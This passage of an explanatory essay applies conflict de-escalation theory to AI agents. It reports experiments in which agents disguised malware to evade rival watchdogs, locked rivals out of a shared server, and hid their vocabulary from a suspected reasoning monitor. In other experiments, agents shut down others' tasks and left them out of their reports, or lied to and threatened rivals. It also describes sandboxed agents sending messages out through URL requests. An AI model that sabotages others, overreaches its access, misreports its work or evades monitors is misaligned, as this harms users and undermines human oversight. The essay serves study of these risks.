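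A more patient aggressor could match several small concessions to get a large one, such as an hour in which B switches off its backups. B should therefore never make a concession that would let A gain more from betrayal than from continued peace.

### Axelrod on cyber conflict

Tit for tat assumes that A knows who attacked it and how badly. Axelrod (2022), in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, argued that states often lack this knowledge in cyber conflicts, which can make these conflicts much harder to de-escalate than conventional ones. He identified five obstacles for states, and the last column of the table applies them to AI agents.

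| Obstacle | In a cyber conflict between states | Between AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The victim may not know who attacked | Often worse, because one principal can run many copies under different accounts |
| Uncertain effects | An attack may do far more or less damage than intended, or hit somebody else | Similar, though an agent may be able to rehearse on a copy of the system |
| Hidden readiness | Neither side can see the other stand down | Worse, because an agent can resume its attack within seconds |
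| No shared scale of escalation | The two sides disagree about which acts are serious | May ease if principals give both agents the same ranked list of acts |
| Weak norms | Few specific rules indicate what response is appropriate | May ease on one server, where the owner can set rules |

Axelrod used the Cuban missile crisis to explain hidden readiness. The Soviet Union could see that American forces were on high alert, so it could also see when the United States lowered the alert. But an AI agent that has paused its attack looks the same as one that is choosing its next target. A human administrator could help by withdrawing the agent's permission to kill other accounts' processes and showing both sides the change.

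Attribution errors can spread a feud to agents that had no part in it. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) modelled this in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, where players sometimes treated one partner according to what another had just done. They placed one player that always defected among 24 that used tit for tat. Defection eventually spread to the whole group. When the other players forgave one defection in three, only the defector's neighbours did noticeably worse.

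Axelrod's simplest remedy is to answer the latest attack with a slightly weaker one. How much weaker it must be depends on how accurately each side judges the attacks it receives. In an experiment described in the Macmillan textbook, volunteers who tried to press on another person's finger as hard as someone had pressed on theirs used about 40 percent more force. If both sides in a feud make this error and aim at 80 percent of the last attack, each reply is still 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 times as strong as the one before. Both would have to aim below 71 percent for the fight to subside. If only A holds back while B tries to match each attack, A has to aim at about half the strength of the last one. Software can count killed jobs exactly, but A may still overestimate an attack if it counts every later delay as part of the damage.

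A weaker reply may look like a failed attack, so Axelrod also advised stating the intention clearly and backing it with an action that requires some sacrifice. A government can accept blame for its share of a crisis, or postpone demands that the other side cannot meet. Either step makes it harder to rally its public for more fighting, which makes its wish for peace more believable. An AI agent has no public to rally, so it gives up much less by apologizing. An apology from its principal would be more believable, because the principal has customers and a reputation to lose.

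A government can also avoid public pressure to retaliate by saying nothing about an attack. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, every response open to Syria risked unacceptable escalation, and Syria did not acknowledge the attack. A has less need for silence if it has no audience, but its principal may demand a response after learning of the attack.

Axelrod warned about spoilers, third parties that attack because they want the conflict to continue. In one hypothetical case, A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that B's truce offer is sincere. An insincere B would attack in the first hour 80 percent of the time. If B is sincere, there is still a 20 percent chance that agent C will attack in that hour and leave B to take the blame. If an attack comes in that hour, the probability that B broke its word is only about 31 percent, so A should look for other evidence before it ends the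 truce. Axelrod gave the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 as an example of escalating on weak evidence. After a real attack on an American destroyer, President Johnson treated ambiguous signs of a second attack as real and used them to justify escalating the Vietnam War, although the second attack probably never happened.

A side can back down only if it can stop its own weapons. Axelrod recommended building cyber weapons that their owners can switch off, keeping them under central control, and making sure that allies and volunteer hackers will stop as well. He proposed that states publicly commit to designing their weapons this way. AI agents face the same problem when they delegate. If A accepts a truce but an agent it started earlier keeps killing B's computing jobs, B has good reason to think that A lied. Before offering a truce, A needs a list of every process acting for it and a way to stop each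 one.

### How readily language models forgive

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used above. The models made 31,949 decisions and gave a short written reason for each. They saw the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round, but could not send messages. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them.

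The last tournament started with four copies each of three language models, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and a player that moved at random. The table shows how often each model cooperated immediately after a defection.

| Model | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% | 5 |
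| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 6 |

The second column measures forgiveness, and the third is a rough sign of contrition. Claude and GPT-4o mini both forgave more often than the safe limit of one in three. If Claude forgave at this rate regardless of the opponent's earlier moves, an opponent that always defected would average 3.5 a round. But the models could see earlier rounds, and Claude did defect against the random player after detecting that the player had defected more often than it had cooperated, so an opponent that always defected might earn less. Gemini forgave about one time in ten. Between two players that make errors, that rate would bring most of the benefit of generosity at little risk.

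These rates vary between tournaments. In earlier tournaments, where most opponents were simple programs, GPT-4o mini forgave between 16 and 23 percent of the time and Gemini between 0 and 11 percent. Both forgave more when Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back into the population in every phase. The researchers interpreted this as adaptation to a noisier environment, but the mix of opponents had also changed, and they ran each tournament only once.

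When each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated only 2 percent of the time and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 percent of the time and died out. Its forgiveness rarely helped it because most matches ended before an opponent could reciprocate.

A random player is also a poor substitute for an agent that defects by accident. It defects half the time regardless of how others treat it, so forgiving it is a mistake. An agent that has made one error after a week of peace will probably cooperate again if the other side lets it. None of the tournaments changed a move that a model had chosen, so they do not show whether a model would forgive such an error or admit to one of its own. Chupilkin's games could not show this either, because any attack ended them.

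An agent needs to think harder about its opponent after an apparent attack, because it has to decide whether the attack was deliberate. The models' written reasons suggest that they instead think about the opponent less, which could be an obstacle to backing down. In the sample that Payne and Alloui-Cros analysed, Gemini discussed its opponent's likely strategy in 79 percent of its reasons after the opponent cooperated, but in 70 percent after the opponent defected. GPT-4o mini and its predecessor together showed a smaller drop, from 87 to 85 percent.

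The models were small even by 2025 standards, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) examines the size of the payoffs and the language of the game, which these tournaments left out. Language also made a large difference in Touchent's nuclear scenarios, so a forgiveness rate measured in English may not hold for an agent whose principal writes in Japanese.

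## How fighting agents reached a truce on a shared server

The players in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments could not write to each other, and they could lose only points when an opponent defected. In an experiment that Anthropic published on 13 August 2026, agents fought over a working program on a shared server, where they could destroy each other's work but also leave each other notes. Anthropic called the result a "turf war". Many of the fights ended in a truce, although the agents' instructions were only to rewrite the program.

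### One program, three sets of orders

Each run used three copies of one Claude model. Each copy had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs separately from the others. A fourth virtual machine ran the server side of a Python program. One agent had orders to move this code to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 runs per model and observed each for four hours.

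The agents could write their versions side by side, but only one could be live. When the Go agent put its version into service, it displaced the Rust agent's, and the Rust agent could do the same in return. Having the live version was the kind of indivisible prize that Powell discussed. The agents could have drawn lots for it, but each first had to find out that the other existed.

### From obstruction to sabotage

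Each model soon mistook the others' changes for deliberate obstruction. Jervis described the same failure of empathy between states, but here three parties made the mistake at once.

The agents then began to attack each other. They locked each other out of the server, ran programs that kept killing their rivals' processes, and disguised hostile code as another agent's. Anthropic described the attacks as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Opus 4.6, one of the older models, planned to disguise its Rust version as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would not target it. Opus 4.8 planned to make an attack program look like a harmless system monitor.

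Disguising programs made the suspicion between agents harder to undo. An agent whose process has died may suspect a crash, but a rival's disguised program is hard to explain innocently. An agent that found one had more reason to be suspicious, even though its rival had at first only been following different orders.

Agents can also misidentify what is attacking them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, describes a slightly faulty set-up in which many copies of the model killed agents that shared their resources. Some copies began to disguise their vocabulary because they believed a filter was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords and killing their processes. Rival agents were actually killing the processes, so changing their vocabulary could not protect them.

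An agent may be the first to cause harm without believing that anyone is hostile. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from six families on 268 conflicts in which an existing task already held something the agent needed, such as disk space, graphics memory or a meeting room. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. GPT-5.5, for example, shut down a running AI service to free a graphics processor, then reported only that its training job was running. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for a client.

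After 31.9 percent of these takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks made takeovers rarer but did not stop them. The existing tasks were ordinary programs and bookings, so nothing resisted. If another agent had been running them, it would have found its work destroyed without explanation, much like the agents on Anthropic's server.

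### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | None of these happened within four hours |

About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98 percent) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

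A run can settle quickly without settling peacefully, for example when one agent locks out both rivals in ten minutes. Passivity is also hard to count as peace, because the agent that keeps working gets everything it wanted without agreeing to anything, just as if it had won by force.

An agent could also understand its rivals and still consider attacking them. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it could take away the other two agents' access, which it described as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but it weighed this against an endless struggle that would leave the live program unusable. So it no longer saw the others simply as enemies, and it recognized that the fight was bad for everyone. That recognition can lead an agent either to seek a truce or to try to end the fight quickly by winning it.

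### What the agents did to make peace

In many of the successful runs, the agents first recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. A saboteur would keep attacking whatever anyone proposed, but an agent with different orders might stop if it understood the problem. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, said that two agents can cause a security incident because neither understands the other's authority. The Rust agent had to work out that the Go agent meant no harm and had been given its task by someone entitled to assign it.

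Anthropic had not set up a channel for the agents, so they then wrote to each other in commit messages and text files. All three were changing the same code, so a note left with that code had a good chance of reaching the others. Many of the notes contained apologies. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly" by running a disguised program. An agent playing contrite tit for tat would act similarly.

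The agents apologized, which took almost no effort, but they also removed their hostile code. The removal was better evidence of their intentions because the others could check whether the attacks had stopped. It wasn't proof, since the agents could have kept copies, but it ended the damage while they talked, and the others might have noticed if an agent resumed its attacks.

Finally, the agents agreed on what to do next, which often meant explaining the conflict and asking for a human to intervene. Standing down stopped the fighting but did not settle which language the program should use. A person with authority over all three tasks could decide that. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in writing for what they had done and asked for a human, so Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs was too sweeping when he told TechRadar that the agents did not report their malicious actions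 to their operators afterwards.

### Why some models made peace more often

Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model consistently considers what other agents are thinking and how they will react. It attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. It also points to a tension between developers wanting agents to work for hours without supervision and wanting them to recognise when to stop and ask. An agent trained to get past every obstacle may treat another agent as an obstacle.

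Training could explain some of the difference between models. Anderson warns that more aggressive training may make agents so eager to finish their tasks that small mistakes lead to surprising conflicts. His example is Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. In that test, Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

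Opus 4.8 also settled its turf wars much faster than Opus 4.6. The same change in training might have contributed to this, but the two models differ in many other ways. Anderson's example does show that a developer can make an agent more aggressive while trying to make it harder to exploit. A developer can also make the opposite mistake and train an agent to give way so easily that it may drop its own task whenever a group asks it to.

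### Lockouts that the winner reversed

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by force. It then reversed what it had done, and the agents agreed on a truce. Anthropic counted these runs as truces, so the 98 percent figure for Mythos 5 includes fights in which an agent used force before the truce.

The reversals are hard to explain with bargaining theory. In Fearon's model, a side makes concessions because fighting would leave it worse off. An agent that has locked out its rivals has already taken the losses from fighting and controls everything in dispute, so it gains nothing by letting them back in. At least for a while, these agents had the kind of overwhelming advantage that worried Patell and Guest, and they gave it up.

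This is encouraging, but the peace depended on the winner's restraint. Its rivals could not have forced the reversal or predicted it. An agent that expects to lose everything after a lockout has good reason to strike first, even if its rival would have relented.

Anthropic concluded that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can be quicker to use force. The Mythos models often locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals while aware that those actions are transgressive. An agent on this server could undo a lockout by restoring the accounts, but if its first move had been to delete the only backup, it could not have undone the damage.

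### Settling the dispute by a performance contest

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents went beyond a ceasefire and agreed on how to choose the winner. They would test the program's performance in each language, and the best version would take over.

In one of these runs, the Rust agent reasoned that all parties should accept "an objective, verifiable criterion". It expected Rust to win, described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and saw the contest as its best honest way to get its version into service. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure because one expects to do well on it. Its concern was how the choice would look to the others, and it wanted criteria that seemed neutral enough for them to accept but would probably still favour Rust.

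The criterion mattered because the languages have different strengths. Rust programs usually run fast, so a speed test suits them. A test of how easily web programmers could maintain the code might have favoured TypeScript. The Go and TypeScript agents ran on the same model as the Rust agent, so they presumably had this information too.

The other two agents could still have had good reason to accept. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and each agent has a one-in-three chance of winning a fight but loses 0.2 by fighting. Fighting is then worth about 0.13 to each. A contest that gives Rust a 70 percent chance and the other two 15 percent each is worth 0.15 to the Go agent, which is slightly better than fighting but less than half of what a fair draw would give it. An agent that proposes the rules can therefore keep most of the benefit of peace for itself, as long as it leaves the others a little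 better off than fighting would.

The agreement is harder to sustain after the contest. With these numbers, the Go agent gets nothing once it has lost, while a new fight would still be worth 0.13 to it, so an agent that cared only about its own task would break the agreement. The Go and TypeScript agents instead conceded the codebase and dropped their users' instructions. Anthropic called the contest a "self-negotiated commitment device", but its account mentions no penalty for a loser that broke the agreement. The losers may have complied because the published result made a breach obvious, or because the model has learned to treat the result of a fair-looking test as binding.

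### Copies making peace with copies

All three agents in a run came from the same model, which probably made peace easier. If one copy thinks of leaving an apology in a commit message, another copy is likely to think of looking there. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning they often make the same choice where people would differ. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate code branches the same name.

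*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) provides some support for this. In the study, agents on the same team had to resolve conflicts without negotiating, mostly when two of them pursued the same goal. The seven models tested produced 8,511 conflicts in all. With five of the models, the agents agreed on more than 90 percent of conflicts in the first round, and with Google's Gemma 4 12B they agreed on 99 percent. However, the results depended strongly on the model, and agents with rival users have more reason to insist on their own claims than these teammates did.

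Shared habits can also start a fight. The copies on Anthropic's server all jumped to the same conclusion about sabotage, so none responded calmly while the others escalated. Anthropic expects more varied behavior from agents in real use, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude.

A group of different models might find it harder to agree. Anthropic's definition of a truce requires every agent to accept it, so a single agent that keeps fighting can prevent one. Suppose two Mythos 5 agents that are always willing to stop fighting share a server with an older model that is willing in only three runs out of ten. They will reach a truce in at most 30 percent of runs, unless they can persuade the older model or overpower it. Runs with a different model in each position would show whether Mythos 5 is good at making peace in general or mainly with other Mythos 5 agents.

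### A fight without a real enemy

None of the agents had set out to harm the others, so they could clear up their mistaken suspicions and calm the conflict by telling the truth about their orders. An agent with orders to do damage could have written the same apology and attacked once the others had removed their defences. In that case, Mythos 5's readiness to make peace might become a liability. Anthropic tested a related weakness with scouts who lied, but no run of the turf war included an impostor.

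An outsider could also provoke a fight between peaceful agents. Krell told TechRadar that an attacker can do this without taking over an agent, by planting signs of hostility in the shared environment for the agent to react to. On Anthropic's server, an attacker could have deleted some of the Rust agent's files and let the Go agent take the blame, acting much like the spoilers in Axelrod's account of cyber conflict.

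The truce rates also don't measure how often such conflicts occur. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the server. It regards the experiment as a stress test of how a conflict escalates and ends. It also objects that Anthropic published a blog post without a formal paper or code, and named no specific case of the real-world behaviour that had inspired the test. The result of 118 truces in 120 runs is consistent with a true rate between about 94 and 99.5 percent, but this range accounts only for sampling error and applies only to this model in this scenario.

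The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the messages, because Anthropic reported no comparison with runs in which the agents could not leave notes. Some fights might have ended anyway once each agent had worked out from the code what the others were trying to do.

A later study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), tested a wider range of models on more ordinary disputes. It gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba tasks such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In all four environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

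When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clear priorities helped. For food orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked each agent from ordering until it had read its messages, which fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task. Those agents could already communicate, but some had acted before reading the others' messages.

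## Machine speed, hotlines and rules agreed in advance

The agents on Anthropic's server had up to four hours to work out who their rivals were, write notes and stop fighting. Many systems act far faster. Suppose A and B each answer an attack with one that is 12 percent stronger, like the feuding pair in the earlier example who overestimated every blow. After 61 replies, the attacks are about 1,000 times as strong as the first one. Two governments that took a day over each reply would need two months to reach that point, which would give diplomats time to negotiate. Two programs that replied ten times a second would reach it in about six seconds, provided they still had targets to attack.

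Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the superpowers kept the proxy wars of the Cold War from growing into a war between themselves partly because they could talk to each other and had hours to decide. They could also restrain the smaller forces they backed, and each knew which acts might bring a nuclear response. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to leave less time for decisions and less room for restraint. If a crisis can be over before anyone contacts the other side, people have to decide some of the response in advance.

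### How a five-second pause helped end a market crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell to about 9 percent below its previous close, then recovered more than half of that loss within about 20 minutes. The trading programs involved reacted to each other without a person in between, and they had opposed interests, though they were not enemies.

In a joint report that September, the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to a large sale on a day when traders were already nervous. A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought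 the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini price falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up holding only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
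| 2:45:28 | The exchange stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had programmed its system to stop matching orders whenever the next trades would move the price too far. During the pause, traders could still place and cancel orders, but no sales went through, so falling prices could not trigger more sales. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back.

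A pause like this de-escalates without the parties exchanging any messages. Everyone stops at the same moment, so nobody has to identify an attacker, believe a promise or be the first to hold back. The exchange did not need to know who or what was causing the crash to stop the trading. American prosecutors took almost five years to charge a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake sell orders that day, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

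We can't tell from one crash whether the pause caused the recovery, since the price might have turned anyway. The pause also covered only one market. Individual shares traded elsewhere, and many kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share.

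Traders who see a pause coming may also rush to act before it. In January 2016 China began halting share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and critics said the rule had encouraged investors to sell while they still could. The regulator then suspended the rule.

The administrator of A and B's cluster could set a similar rule. If agents killed more than five of each other's processes within a second, the server would alert a person and stop all agents from killing each other's processes for ten minutes. But if B locked A out just before the freeze, B would keep its gains for those ten minutes, and might even provoke the freeze for that reason. The server should therefore also restore everyone's accounts and jobs to their state a minute before the freeze, much as the exchanges cancelled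 the extreme trades. Then neither agent could gain from a quick strike, so neither would have to fear one.

Rival armed forces have no administrator. Nobody can freeze both sides' weapons at once, and nobody can restore a sunken ship.

### A wargame with autonomous weapons

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to explore what might happen when such forces meet. The game imagined a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, describes the moves:

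1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. A US cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much.
2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
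3. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. These were the first deaths.
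6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Players used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. Like automatic retaliation, full autonomy can make a threat more believable, but only if the other side notices the setting and interprets it as intended. China may have held back during the exercises because the signal worked, or because it had no plan to attack the ships taking part. Its blockade soon afterwards suggests that the signal did little to deter it elsewhere.

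RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points to two further causes. The American side didn't understand what China's AI was trying to do with one destroyer. Attacking uncrewed machines also seemed to carry little risk, but it drew in the forces that sank the submarine. A pause would have addressed neither cause. An explanation of the blockade might have helped, if China's commanders understood their system's advice well enough to give one.

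RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, since people can stop to think and a wrecked machine gives less cause for revenge than a death. Escalation is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge and put machines at risk, while China left many decisions to AI and had a crew in its submarine. However, China chose when to escalate, and Japan and the United States spent the game reacting. RAND also thought that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, so an enemy may be most willing to challenge the forces that are easiest to control.

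RAND judges that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, especially signals of de-escalation. A ship that turns away may be offering peace, making room to fire or going to refuel, and an officer would use the political context to judge which. This concern has weakened since 2020 for written signals, because language models can read a diplomatic note, but it still applies to a missile-defence program that receives only radar tracks. A machine may also understand a signal and not respond to it. Payne's models, for example, never chose a concession.

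A single wargame can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, such as the one from the sinking of an uncrewed cargo ship to a missile attack on a fleet. But it provides almost no evidence of how likely that route is. Even if chance were the only source of error, an outcome that occurs in one game out of one is consistent with a true rate as low as 2.5 percent. The result also depends on the players, because whoever plays China brings their own idea of how Beijing would behave.

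### From the Moscow hotline to rules for drones

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The two governments opened a direct line the following August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages left less room for misunderstanding. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour.

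In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. The United States sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Without that message, Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft might have feared that the Americans were joining the war.

Two AI systems could exchange such a message in milliseconds, but each would need to know the other's address and be able to check its identity. The message should be a form with fixed entries so that it could not carry an attack. Regular tests would make silence easier to interpret. If B's software acknowledges a test message every second, both before and after A sends a warning, A knows that a broken line is not the reason the warning went unanswered. The line must also reach a person or system with the authority to stop, which an agent that cannot drop its task does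 not have.

Machines would also have to wait for each other's messages. Khrushchev and Kennedy read what arrived before they acted, while the agents in the food-ordering experiment often did not. A and B could each run under a rule that blocks it from launching a stronger attack until it has processed the other side's last message. The rule would need a time limit, or B could hold A back indefinitely by sending one message after another.

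The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with behaviour that a hotline call could not have corrected in time. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other, signal their intended manoeuvres in an agreed code, and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

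The agreement banned acts that the other crew could see, so a breach was obvious to the people it endangered. It did not limit weapons or require either side to prove its good intentions. However, it applied only on the high seas. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union regarded as its own.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems in 2021. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet others, to lower the risk of accidental escalation and make it clearer whether a person intended what the machine did. A human captain who comes too close can explain by radio, but a drone needs an agreed way to show that it has lost contact with its operators, and a safe default, such as turning away and slowing down.

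Programmers can write a rule like this into a drone's control software, which would follow it more consistently than a tired crew. But an opponent that knows a drone will always turn away at 500 metres can herd the drone wherever it likes. The agreement would have to forbid herding as well, and it would work best if each navy could test its drones against a simulation of the other's, since neither would want to hand over its real code.

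Rules about visible conduct also avoid the problem of verifying what is inside a weapon, which has held back other kinds of arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can distinguish a safe AI model from a dangerous one in this way, but a ship's radar can show whether a drone turned away.

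### Confidence-building measures for AI

Hotlines and naval rules are both confidence-building measures, steps that rivals agree in advance to lower the risk of misreading each other. Arms control sets limits on weapons, whereas these measures rely on openness and cooperation. A workshop organised by OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for measures that would suit large AI models. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the results:

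- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- published descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it
- records or watermarks that show where content came from
- joint exercises, including attempts to break each other's systems
- sharing datasets and tests

Watermarks belong on the list because a forged video of a leader ordering an attack could start a crisis, and a government denying the video by telephone would need a way to show that it is false.

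Shoker and colleagues favour such measures because they are usually voluntary, need fewer parties than a treaty and can start small. Governments can also adapt them as quickly as the technology changes, but can easily abandon them. Since companies build most of the models, officials on a hotline may have to call a company before they can answer a question.

A hotline works only if the other side is willing to answer. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister, and Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. China had received the request and had the authority to respond, so it chose to refuse, probably to express anger.

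A line between senior leaders is therefore most likely to fail when tempers are high. Lines that junior officers use every day are harder to use for political gestures. From 2015, American and Russian officers spoke regularly about their flights over Syria, even while their governments were at odds. That line showed a different weakness in February 2018, when American officers used it to ask about a force advancing on their position near Khasham. The Russians replied that the force was not theirs, and the American strikes that followed killed Russian mercenaries.

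### The planned US–China channel

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Both governments then confirmed the plan in separate statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House described a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. China's statement used the term AI throughout. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

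On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel should carry rapid warnings of serious AI incidents. The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks had not started, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

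The channel's usefulness will depend on these details. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, and Beijing had called on the day the company announced the breach. If an American official had then called OpenAI, it would have said in good faith that it knew of no connection. OpenAI did not find the stolen credentials until four days later. The channel would need a duty to answer, and also a duty to search the logs and call back by a fixed time.

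A warning can also reveal a weakness. A government that reports losing control of its best model tells its rival that the model exists and that its safeguards failed. It may keep quiet about anything short of a disaster unless both sides have agreed in advance which incidents they must report, and make reports routinely enough that a rare serious one is less embarrassing.

### Hotlines that agents can use

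In September 2026, news outlets reported on two hotlines through which AI agents can tell people about other agents' misconduct. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) linked the hotlines to a series of recent incidents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built one of them, the AI Contact Hotline. He was also one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

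Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d'autres IA* (2026) explains how an agent makes a report. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agents can do little on the internet except fetch web pages. To use Greenblatt's hotline, an agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests, and the site's server receives the message with the request. Greenblatt also publishes encryption keys that agents can use to stop anyone else from reading their reports. The other service, Agent Hotline, is for agents with full internet access, though people can use it too. Agents send a report with a one-line command and can choose to make it public.

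Agents may not use either. George Ingrebretsen of the AI Village project, quoted by Begeek, said that only five or six of thousands of agents in the Hugging Face attack considered raising the alarm, and none did. A hotline gives an agent that wants to report somewhere to do it, but doesn't help if the agent never thinks of reporting or decides against it.

If agents did start reporting one another, most reports might be wrong. Suppose 10,000 agents are at work and ten are misbehaving. Colleagues report half of the ten and mistakenly report 1 percent of the innocent agents. The hotline then receives about 100 false reports and five true ones. A hostile agent could add more false reports by denouncing its rivals, so whoever reads the reports needs access to logs before acting.

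The method behind Greenblatt's hotline also creates a security risk. Begeek compares it to an incident on a German wiki, where rogue agents used page requests to write messages. An agent that can send a report this way can also send a stolen password, so a careful administrator may block both. Permitting requests only to the hotline would reduce this risk, because any secret would at least go to someone the administrator has chosen to trust.

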